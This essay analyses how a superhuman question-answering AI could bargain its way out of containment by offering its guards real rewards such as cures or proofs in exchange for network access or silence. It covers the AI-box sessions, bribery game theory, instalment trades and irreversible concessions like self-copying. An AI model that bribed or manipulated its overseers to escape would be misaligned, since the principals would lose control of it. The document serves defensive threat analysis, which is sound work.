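# Real rewards and false promises when a superhuman question-answering AI bargains with its guards

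## Question-answering AI, its guards, and the difference between fraud and bribery

A question-answering AI, which researchers usually call an oracle, is a proposed design for a powerful AI that can do nothing except answer questions. The restriction is meant to make the AI safer. An AI with a bank account and an internet connection could do a great deal of damage if its goals turned out wrong. One that only prints text on a screen looks far easier to contain, and it could still provide drug designs, proofs and forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the main worry about this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Even if the containment is perfect and the AI can affect the world only through its answers, people read those answers, and some of those people can let it out.

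Armstrong and O'Rourke list several ways the AI might get its guards to release it: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that indirectly lead to its release by changing the world. They are right to list bribery separately, because it differs from fraud, in which the promised gains never come. An AI that outclassed human chemists and mathematicians might really have the cure or the proof, and might hand it over as agreed. Much of the usual advice about tricks would be useless to a guard who is offered a real reward.

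### The parties

The *system* is the question-answering AI, which its builders intend to affect the world only through its answers. A *reader* is anyone who reads those answers. A *guard* is a reader who can grant the system more freedom or who must report its misconduct. For example, a chemist who receives a printed formula is a reader, and she is also a guard if her job includes reporting suspicious answers. The guard acts on behalf of a *principal*, the organisation or the public that relies on her. A *concession* is whatever the system wants from the guard, such as network access, a favourable report or silence about something she saw.

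To say that the system "wants" a concession means only that it selects outputs because they tend to bring the concession about. The word implies nothing about an inner life. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the system picks one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, which end the episode with some reward. The output e leads by some route to escape, which carries the highest reward available, so a system that maximises reward picks e.

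The model rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the AI has unlimited intelligence and that some e exists, because a design that is safe under them should also be safe under milder ones. But it reduces the guard's decision to an arrow from e to escape, which is the same whether e swindles him or pays him. That is enough for an engineer who wants to remove e from the AI's options, but the guard's employer has to know whether she is protecting him against fraud or bribery.

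### Does it arrive, and whose duty does it break?

The offers a guard could receive fall into four cases, depending on whether the promised reward arrives and whether accepting the offer breaks a duty to someone else. A *lure* is a promised reward that the system will not deliver. A *real reward* is a benefit that the system does deliver. A *bribe* is a real reward that a guard receives for a concession that breaks the guard's duty.

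| | The promised thing arrives | The promised thing never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepting breaks a duty** | Bribery: the guard gains and the principal bears the cost | A corrupt bargain that is also a fraud: the principal and the guard both lose |
| **Accepting breaks no duty** | An open trade | Plain fraud: whoever accepted the offer loses |

Suppose a reviewer at a laboratory that runs such a system reads its answers before anyone else does and can approve changes to its connections. His daughter has a disease that no existing drug treats well. In one answer, the system offers him a treatment that will work for her in return for network access.

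The guard betrays the laboratory by opening the connection, whether or not the AI's offer is true. If the offer is a lie, the treatment never comes or does nothing, and he has been defrauded. If it is true, the treatment works, the girl gets well, and he has taken a bribe.

Whether or not the treatment arrives, a system that the laboratory meant to keep offline is online without its consent. For the reviewer, though, the two outcomes are very different. We therefore need to ask both whether the treatment arrives, which determines what happens to him and his daughter, and whether he broke a duty to his employer.

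For the bottom row of the table, suppose instead that the reviewer reports the offer and the laboratory's directors, who have the authority to accept it, agree to the connection. If the treatment works, they have made an open trade. If it doesn't, the system has defrauded them, and the reviewer has done nothing wrong. An open trade can still be a terrible idea, because the directors' approval doesn't make the network connection any safer.

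The difference between fraud and bribery matters to a director before the connection is opened, because the two call for different precautions. Afterwards, her loss is the same whether or not the girl recovers. Suspicion and checking help against fraud. If the reviewer shows the formula to a good pharmacologist and she finds that it can't work, the offer no longer tempts him. But if the formula does work, the check makes matters worse, because the reviewer now knows that the offer is good. Training a guard only to detect lies doesn't prepare him for a genuine offer. Nor does the reviewer have to be greedy or callous to accept it. He wants a child to live, so a guard's concern for other people is no defence in itself.

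Fraud and bribery also differ in how likely they are to be reported. The victim of a plain fraud has every reason to complain. A guard who broke his duty for a false promise can complain only by confessing, but he is angry and has nothing left to protect. A guard who got what he bargained for, such as his daughter's health, has reason to keep the bargain secret.

The table describes outcomes, but the guard has to decide before they happen. A lure and a real reward may look alike to him then, and he acts on whichever he believes the offer to be. If he accepts a lure because he thinks it is a real reward, he has tried to take a bribe and failed. A reward can also be partly delivered, as when a treatment slows the disease without curing it. The line between the two columns is therefore less sharp than it looks in the table. The line between the rows depends on what the guard's job requires,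 and a principal can draw it in advance.

### The AI-box sessions

The best-known test of guards is a series of chat sessions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began in 2002. People kept telling him that a dangerous AI could be kept in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. He replied that an AI smarter than any human would talk its way out. Some of them said that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI against a volunteer guard, or "gatekeeper". They would talk in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance to refuse, as firmly as he liked, and Yudkowsky would pay him if he did refuse.

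Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. The players had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky (2002) then announced a fuller protocol, based on both sessions, in *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post of 6 July. He says he had followed its rules for the AI player all along.

Secondary accounts conflict about who won, so it is best to start with the account by Yudkowsky, who played the AI. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay online by December 2008, he reports that both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out. Strangers then began to offer him thousands of dollars, one of them $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. He played three more sessions, won one, lost the next two and stopped, for a total of three releases in five sessions. He never added the later sessions to the protocol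 page, so it covers only the first two.

Some evidence from the time supports the early results. On 9 July 2002 a member of the mailing list remarked that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times, and Yudkowsky replied without correcting him. The rules also require the gatekeeper to announce a release, so a win doesn't rest on the AI player's word alone.

Later retellings are less precise. Armstrong and O'Rourke write in a footnote that the AI player in such informal experiments has a surprisingly high rate of success, which fits the first three sessions better than all five. According to a blog post, *AI in a Box Experiment*, about 60% of gatekeepers kept the box shut, but in Yudkowsky's own account 60% is the share who opened it. Either the blogger swapped the sides or the figure includes sessions that other people ran.

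Three releases in five may sound alarming. As evidence about bribery it is worth very little, and the reasons lie in the rules.

In every session, the gatekeeper did better financially by refusing. In 2002 the gatekeeper earned $10 or $20 for refusing, and in the later sessions would-be gatekeepers offered to pay if they let the AI out. A bribe does the opposite, because the guard profits by giving in. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes sessions but only one of the three high-stakes ones. The larger stakes may have made the gatekeepers more resistant, but the players also differed. By his account, the later ones were mostly curious and didn't seem sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, and five games are too few to separate the two explanations.

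Yudkowsky's protocol also bars the AI player from offering the gatekeeper anything outside the game. The simulated AI may promise anything, but the person playing it may not promise the other player $100 after the session, or have a friend do so. Yudkowsky grants that such an offer might be a creative solution, but it isn't what he set out to test. He also says he did not bribe the other player. One reader he quotes was baffled that anyone could be so convincing without a "tangible incentive" to offer, the element the experiment leaves out.

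The rules do allow rewards within the fiction. A gatekeeper may not stall by demanding something that nobody can simulate. If he says he will open the box only for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and both must treat the cure as supplied. The AI player also decides the results of any test, so the gatekeeper can't declare that the cure failed. These rules are sensible for a two-hour game, but they mean that the players settle by agreement whether the promised thing arrives, which is what separates a lure from a real reward. The gatekeeper gains nothing real from the pretend cure and may lose his $10.

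The game also leaves out the other element of bribery, a duty to someone else. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release, with both the social right and the physical ability to order it. A right to decide doesn't rule out bribery, since an official who may grant licences still owes it to the public to grant them on their merits, and a bribe induces him to breach that duty. But the gatekeeper in the game has no employer to answer to and no colleague who might find out. He may not insist on a committee or consult real friends during the session, and may only ask the AI player to rebut advice from imaginary ones.

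The concession also differs, because the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI go. Under the rules, a gatekeeper has not lost by accepting the blueprint of a dangerous machine or by granting a limited internet connection, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The reviewer in the example could approve such a connection and still be recorded as having held out.

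Neither player in the AI-box experiments may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and telling themselves that it would never have worked on them. This secrecy served his purpose, which he explained to a sceptic on the list in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He wanted to show people who can't imagine being convinced that they are wrong about this, and a single release is some evidence that they are. But outsiders can't tell whether any promised reward, even a fictional one, played a part in any of the five sessions. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

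It is unclear whether the sessions understate or overstate the danger. A human played the AI. A superhuman system might argue better and could also give the guard real rewards, so in that respect the sessions understate the danger. But a gatekeeper who frees a pretend AI harms nobody, whereas a real guard would have to consider their career and possibly a great many lives.

Yudkowsky sketched variants that are closer to the reviewer's situation. In one, the gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but has no social right to do so. In another, committee members are allowed to free the AI only by acting together, though each is able to do it alone. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely. Yudkowsky said he had no time to run these variants and left them to anyone who did.

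## Which rewards a system can deliver and how a reader can check them

The reviewer in the earlier example can't tell from a printed formula whether it will cure his daughter. If the system had offered him a mathematical proof instead, a computer might have checked it the same day. Rewards differ greatly in how long they take to check and in how much the reader knows after a successful check. The table orders five rewards by the approximate time a thorough check takes.

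| Reward | Time for a check | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Minutes to hours, once the proof exists as code | The formal statement follows from its axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one the reader cares about |
| Market forecast | Until the forecast's date; months for a track record | The forecast came true | Whether luck or skill produced it |
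| Working software | Minutes for a test, months for an audit | The program works in the tested cases | What it does in other cases, and what else it does |
| Drug design | Weeks for binding to a target, years for trials in patients | The drug passed that stage | Rare harms and late ones |
| Economic plan | Years to decades | The economy did well or badly under the plan | Whether the plan was the cause |

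A reader can wait to use a proof until somebody has checked it, but she has to act on a price forecast before she knows whether it is right, because it is worthless after the date it predicts. She takes the first forecast on trust, and only a run of correct ones gives her evidence. Even a run can mislead her. Someone who guesses at random whether a price will rise or fall gets ten guesses right in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, so a run of ten looks like skill. But a swindler can guarantee that one person sees such a run by sending each of 1,024 people a different sequence of ten forecasts. To judge a system's forecasts, a reader needs to see all of them, including the ones other people received.

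Software is hard to check thoroughly. A reader can run a program in minutes and see that it sorts her invoices, but her test covers only the cases she thought of. Unlike a proof on paper, the program also acts on her computer. Sarma and Hay (2017) explain in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that where mistakes would have serious consequences, engineers verify properties of software with theorem provers, programs that check a formal argument step by step. But such a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A program proved to sort invoices correctly might also send copies of them elsewhere, unless somebody has also proved that it doesn't. Sarma and Hay warn that answers that are hard to verify could let a system carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge.

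An economic plan is the hardest of the five to check. Suppose a finance ministry adopts the system's plan and incomes rise for ten years. Trade, technology and the weather will also have changed, and nobody can rerun the decade without the plan to see whether it caused the rise. The ministry may also have come to depend on the system's advice, a harm that income figures don't measure.

### What AI has supplied in mathematics

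By late 2026, AI systems had produced many results that could be checked quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

The largest delivery came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

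Checking takes much longer than three hours. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also reworked 14 others, and its representative said about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

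Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, in some of the proofs that nobody has yet checked in Lean. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Like the person who received ten correct market calls, outsiders see only a selection and can't work out from it how often the model is wrong.

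Some of the manuscripts are hard for anyone to check by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recalls that a colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Lee also asked one of OpenAI's public models about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. The second model may be the one in error, so a reader who checks one AI's answer with another still has to decide which to believe.

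### What a machine check certifies

A Lean check comes closer to certainty than any other check in the table, but it verifies only the code. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepts any axioms an author has added and can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post about an earlier batch of OpenAI results, describes these limits.

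OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had the second of these problems. The model took about 88 hours to develop the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the paper does. The team examined one estimate, in Lemma 8.6, in detail. A successful run of the code therefore doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

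The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a reader who hears that a computer has checked "the proof" still needs to know which proof it checked, and finding out requires someone to compare the two line by line.

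On 26 October OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Here too the Lean code differs from the paper. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the code proves a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the experts had not yet given their verdict in early November.

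The same result shows that a true answer can have side effects that checking its proof doesn't reveal, including effects on work built on the opposite assumption. Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might need re-examination or become irrelevant if the disproof holds. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the disproof doesn't directly break any encryption in use, but that its wider effect on the assumptions behind digital security would depend on details researchers are still working out.

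Outsiders can't yet check some claimed results. OpenAI also announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it, which is a sensible precaution. A seller of information also has a reason to withhold it, since a buyer who has read the whole proof already has it.

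A correct result may also be less new than it looks. Experts who read OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. The model had actually found published solutions that the list's keeper had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, and the proofs were still correct. But a guard weighing a bargain should care whether a result is new, because one that is already published isn't worth any concession.

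### What AI has supplied in biology

Biological designs take longer to check because someone has to make the molecule and test it. In the protein experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, two Claude models designed minibinders, which are small proteins designed to bind tightly to a target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target this way. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs and found that 354 bound. These included binders for 14 of the 15 targets with usable data.

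Depending on the setup, between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. The design sessions lasted one or two days, whereas laboratory testing takes weeks. Anthropic had an interest in a good result, but outside laboratories did the measuring, so this evidence is much stronger than a company's word. It shows that the proteins stick to their targets in a laboratory, but whether any of them would help or harm a patient is still unknown. Anthropic calls a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug, and minibinders are not a standard kind of drug.

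Chemists can also confirm fairly quickly that a vial holds the promised compound. In a second test, a Claude model analysed a laboratory's raw measurements in under 25 minutes and estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. The reviewer could therefore learn within weeks whether the drug for his daughter is pure and binds to its target. Finding out whether it is safe would take years, which she may not have, and if he bargains sooner he is relying on a partial check.

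Anthropic's best-known biological finding is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model, working as agents, spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and picked 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

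One agent flagged a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for an unusual version of the enzyme and a protein whose function is unknown. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists ran the follow-up experiments but don't yet know what the enzyme and its neighbours do. Other scientists have not reviewed the results, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary.

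Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched his own unpublished work. His group had studied the same thing for four years and had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He later said that Claude had been able to access parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages, and that the two findings concern the same genes in the same viruses, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026).

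Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and says he can't demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Laboratory work can settle what the enzyme does, but establishing where the idea came from would take records of what the model saw in training and during the search. Without such records, a guard bargaining with a system could end up rewarding it for something the guard's own colleagues had typed into it.

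### Frauds that pay at first

A cautious guard might test the system by asking for a small reward first, but fraudsters often pass such tests. Charles Ponzi did, as the US Supreme Court described in *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924). He started borrowing in December 1919 with $150 of his own, and promised lenders $150 in 90 days for every $100 they lent. To attract more lenders, he paid in full after 45 days. Within eight months he had borrowed $9,582,000 and owed $14,374,000. He invested none of it and paid early lenders with money from later ones, so each new loan left him deeper in debt.

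An early lender who checked would have found that Ponzi paid ahead of schedule, in money she could spend. But she couldn't have learned from this where the money came from or whether the next payment would arrive. The Court ruled that lenders who had recovered their money in the final rush had to return it so that the other creditors could share in it.

Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, also paid many of its customers for years. Some withdrew more than they had deposited. In 2011 a US federal appeals court approved a method of settling claims that subtracts each customer's withdrawals from their deposits. Under this method, these "net winners" had no claim to the further profits on their statements, because those profits were fictitious. The FBI's warnings about cryptocurrency fraud describe a smaller version of the same pattern, in which victims can withdraw a little money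 early on but can't withdraw the rest.

In all these cases the victim received a real reward and then a lure from the same person. A highly capable system could deliver rewards more reliably than Ponzi, who had no source of income and was bound to run out of money. A system that can design drugs could deliver a hundred useful designs. But 99 good answers don't prove that the hundredth is harmless. A record of delivered rewards is good evidence of what the system can do, but much weaker evidence of what it will do once it has the concession.

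### What a correct cure reveals about the system

After a check has confirmed the cure, the guard still has to decide whether to open the network connection. To decide, he needs to know what the system would do with the connection, which a pharmacologist cannot learn from the cure's formula.

A short calculation makes the point precise. Call a system hostile if it would use extra freedom against the people it is supposed to serve, and suppose the guard starts from a 10% probability that his system is hostile. This figure and the others below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose also that hostile and harmless systems deliver a correct cure equally often, with some probability *d*. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, then yields:

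P(hostile | correct cure) = (0.10 × *d*) / (0.10 × *d* + 0.90 × *d*) = 0.10

The *d* cancels, so the guard's probability that the system is hostile stays at 10%. Equal rates are a reasonable assumption for a very capable system, because a hostile one that wants the guard's trust also has a reason to deliver. Small differences between the rates barely change the result. If harmless systems delivered a correct cure 90% of the time and hostile ones 80%, the probability of hostility would fall only to about 9%.

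The terms of the offer can tell him much more. Suppose hostile systems tie a reward to a concession 50% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time. Then:

P(hostile | tied offer) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are hostile and 900 are harmless, and that 50 of the hostile ones and 45 of the harmless ones make a tied offer. For a guard who receives one, the probability that the system is hostile rises from 10% to about 53%. If he then tests the cure and it works, the probability stays there, provided that hostile and harmless systems that make such offers deliver equally often.

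The result depends heavily on the 5% rate for harmless systems. These systems sometimes need more access to do their work. In the protein experiment, for example, Anthropic's staff approved network requests from the model while it was designing binders. If guards counted every such request as a tied offer, the 5% might rise to 20%, and the same calculation would give only 22%. A guard should therefore distinguish a system that needs a connection to finish a job from one that withholds a finished answer until it gets the connection.

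The absence of a tied offer only partly reassures the guard. On the original numbers, it lowers the probability of hostility from 10% to about 5.5%, because half of the hostile systems don't make such offers either. The share that do could be lower than 50%, since a hostile system that anticipated the guard's reasoning could deliver the cure and ask for nothing. If hostile systems made tied offers as rarely as harmless ones, the guard's estimate would stay at 10% whether or not he received one.

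## Trading when neither side can enforce the agreement

Suppose the reviewer has decided to open the network connection in return for a drug that cures his daughter. He and the system still have to carry out the trade. A hospital can sue a supplier that takes its money and ships nothing, but the reviewer and the system can't sue each other. Their deal is a *side agreement*, a private bargain that no court will enforce, so it holds only as long as each side has its own reasons to keep it.

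Information is particularly hard to trade this way. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. Economists call this Arrow's paradox. Human sellers get around it with patents and confidentiality agreements, which courts enforce, but the system has no such protection. If it lets a pharmacologist see the formula before the reviewer opens the connection, the reviewer already has what he wanted. If it describes only the drug's effects, he has to trust its description.

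A computer could check a mathematical proof in Lean out of the reader's sight and report only that it passed. The reader would then know that a proof exists without having seen it, but both sides would have to trust whoever runs the computer. A drug is harder to verify without revealing it, because whoever makes the molecule for testing knows its structure.

A guard can take back some concessions but not others. He can withdraw a favourable report, and if he has agreed to keep quiet about something, he can speak up at any time. But if he connects the AI to a network, unplugging the cable a minute later doesn't undo the concession if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

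### A game with two moves

The simplest version of the trade has two moves. The system delivers the reward or doesn't, and the guard grants the concession or doesn't. Let the reward be worth 10 to the guard. The concession is worth 100 to the system and costs the guard 4, for the trouble and the risk to his job. Let supplying the reward cost the system 1. The numbers are illustrative, and they give these payoffs:

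| What happens | Guard | System |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side delivers | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides deliver | 10 − 4 = 6 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Only the system delivers | 10 | −1 |
| Only the guard delivers | −4 | 100 |

Suppose the system has to move first. Once the guard has the formula, he gets 10 if he does nothing and 6 if he opens the connection, so he does nothing if he cares only about his own payoff. A system that foresees this doesn't send the formula, because it would lose 1. If the guard moves first and opens the connection, the system gets 100 by withholding the formula and 99 by sending it, so it withholds it. A guard who foresees this keeps the connection closed. The trade fails in either order, although both sides would have gained from it. This failure benefits the laboratory, which isn't in the table but would be harmed by the connection.

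In practice neither side can be sure what the other will do. A guard who moves first and expects delivery with probability *p* gains 10*p* − 4 on average, so the trade is worth it to him only if *p* is above 40%. A system that moves first and expects the guard to return the favour with probability *q* gains 100*q* − 1 on average, which is positive if *q* is above 1%. It would still come out ahead on average if 98 guards out of 100 took the reward and did nothing. So when the system gives up little by providing a reward and gains a lot from the concession, a guard may well receive the reward first.

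### Instalments and irreversible concessions

The two sides can reduce the risk by trading in small steps. Suppose they split the deal into ten equal exchanges. In each, the guard makes a concession that leaves him 0.4 worse off and the system 10 better off, and the system gives him a reward that leaves him 1 better off and the system 0.1 worse off. A guard who moves first then risks losing 0.4 at a time instead of 4.

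If both sides know there will be exactly ten exchanges, though, selfish players still won't trade. Whoever moves second in the tenth exchange has no reason to deliver, so the tenth exchange fails. Whoever moves second in the ninth then has no later trade to lose, so the ninth fails too, and so on back to the first. Economists call this reasoning backward induction.

It breaks down when nobody knows which exchange will be the last. Let δ be the probability, after each exchange, that there will be another, and suppose that either side stops dealing for good once the other has cheated. The expected number of later exchanges is then δ/(1 − δ). If the system moves first each time, a guard who cheats saves 0.4 now and gives up 0.6 in every later exchange. He does better by keeping his side if:

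0.6 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4, which means δ ≥ 0.4

If the guard moves first, a system that cheats saves 0.1 and gives up 9.9 in every later exchange. It does better by delivering if:

9.9 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.1, which means δ ≥ 0.01

Even a 1% chance of another exchange is enough to make the system deliver what it promised. It will do so on time and out of self-interest, as long as it still needs something from the guard.

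An irreversible concession removes that need and reduces the trade to two moves again. After the system has copied itself to computers the laboratory doesn't control, it gains nothing from further exchanges with this guard and has no reason to send whatever it still owes him. He could insist on the whole reward beforehand, but then he would have no selfish reason to open the connection.

The guard may also misjudge which concession is irreversible. He might grant ten minutes of restricted access as the first of ten small steps. If the system can escape in ten minutes, he has handed over the full 100 for a reward worth 1.

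### A bribery experiment with students

Real people trade over a known number of rounds, even though selfish players should never do so. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999, *An Experimental Bribery Game*) paired students at random, one as a firm and one as a public official, and kept the pairs together for 30 rounds. In the instructions, they called the students player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribes.

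In each round the firm could transfer between 0 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to the official. Making an offer cost the firm a fee of 2, even if the official turned it down. If she accepted, the experimenters tripled the amount, because the same sum means more to an official than to a large firm. The official then chose between an option that paid both players 36 and a favour that paid the firm 56 and herself only 30. With the transfer *t* included, the payoffs were:

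| | Official refuses the favour | Official grants the favour |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Accepted transfer of *t* | Firm 34 − *t*, official 36 + 3*t* | Firm 54 − *t*, official 30 + 3*t* |

A transfer of 6 followed by the favour gives each player 48, compared with 36 each if they do nothing for each other. But an official who takes the 6 and refuses the favour gets 54 and leaves the firm with 28. Everyone knew the game ended after round 30, so backward induction predicts no transfers and no favours.

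The researchers ran three versions with 18 pairs each. In the basic version, the favour affected nobody else. In the second, every favour took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, and this total of 48 talers was more than the pair could gain. The third version kept this harm and added a penalty. Each accepted transfer carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game and sit out the remaining rounds.

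| Version | Average transfer offered | Rounds in which the official granted the favour |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, no penalty | 4.58 | 64.5% |
| Harm to 16 bystanders | 4.52 | 65.0% |
| Harm and a 0.3% penalty | 2.93 | 43.8% |

Bribery developed even though neither side could enforce the agreement. Officials mostly granted the favour after large transfers and refused it after small ones, and firms offered between 2.2 and 3.4 talers more after a favour than after a refusal. In the two versions without a penalty, transfers and favours rose for about ten rounds, held steady, and then dropped in the last few, when the partners had little future cooperation left to protect. Pairs varied widely. In the basic version, one official never granted the favour and two always did.

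The harm to bystanders had no apparent effect. Abbink and colleagues therefore doubt that campaigns about the damage bribery does would change officials' behaviour. This is discouraging for a laboratory that hopes to protect itself by reminding guards what is at stake. But each victim lost only 3 talers at a time, and the players never saw the damage happen. A guard who thinks that a network connection could kill people may well react differently.

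The penalty cut both transfers and favours by roughly a third. Someone who weighed only the expected money should have ignored it. A pair that accepted a transfer in all 30 rounds had a 1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 8.6% chance of losing everything. A 9.4% gain from bribery would have offset that risk, and a transfer of 6 with the favour in every round raised earnings by at least 33%. Most players underestimated how a small risk builds up over many rounds, yet the penalty still deterred them. The researchers suggest correcting that mistake. A guard who ran the same 0.3% risk on each of 250 working days would have about a 53% chance of being detected within the year.

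The result also depends on the pairs staying fixed. A laboratory that leaves one guard with one system for years gives them the same chance to build a relationship, which is an argument for rotating staff.

### Betrayal between corrupt partners

The players in Bonn could cheat each other but not report each other, whereas corrupt partners outside a laboratory can do both. Lambsdorff and Frank argue in *Corrupt Reciprocity* that society benefits from such betrayal, because people who can't trust a partner hesitate to enter a corrupt deal. Lambsdorff and his colleague Mathias Nell have suggested criminal penalties that would make corrupt partners less able to rely on each other.

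In Lambsdorff and Frank's own experiment, each pair dealt only once. Students in Clausthal played businesspeople who had already paid €20 of their €25 to an official in the hope of winning a contract. Students in Passau played the officials, who could report the payment and receive €2, keep the €20 and give the contract to a better firm, or spend €10 on securing the contract for the payer and keep the other €10. A businessperson whose official had kept the money could report the bribe, which took away the official's €20 and the businessperson's last €5. Whenever the payer failed to get the contract, the experimenters gave €8 to Médecins Sans Frontières, which stood in for the public.

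Of the 176 officials, 101 kept the money and did nothing for it, 49 reported the payment, and 26 (15%) delivered the contract. In Bonn, about 65% of rounds without a penalty included favours. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap fits the idea that repetition sustains corrupt deals.

Of the 83 businesspeople whose officials had cheated them by keeping the money, 21 took revenge at their own expense by reporting the bribe. At that rate, an official who cheated could expect €20 × 62/83, or about €15, while one who delivered got €10. Cheating would have been unprofitable if more than half of the cheated businesspeople had retaliated. Of the 12 who had bid at least €1 to have the payment called a bribe rather than a gift, and who then received that wording, six retaliated. Twelve people are too few to establish much, but they illustrate how a reputation for vengeance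 could deter cheating when no court can enforce the agreement.

For this reason Lambsdorff and Frank warn that whistleblowing can strengthen corruption when the motive is revenge. They want the law to encourage people to report at once, or after a completed deal, and to discourage them from threatening to report because a partner has cheated them. A laboratory could likewise treat a guard leniently if he accepts a reward and then reports it. A guard who has kept silent once may do so again because the system could reveal the first occasion. He can escape that threat only if the punishment for confessing is light enough for him to accept, so leniency would also weaken any hold the system has over him.

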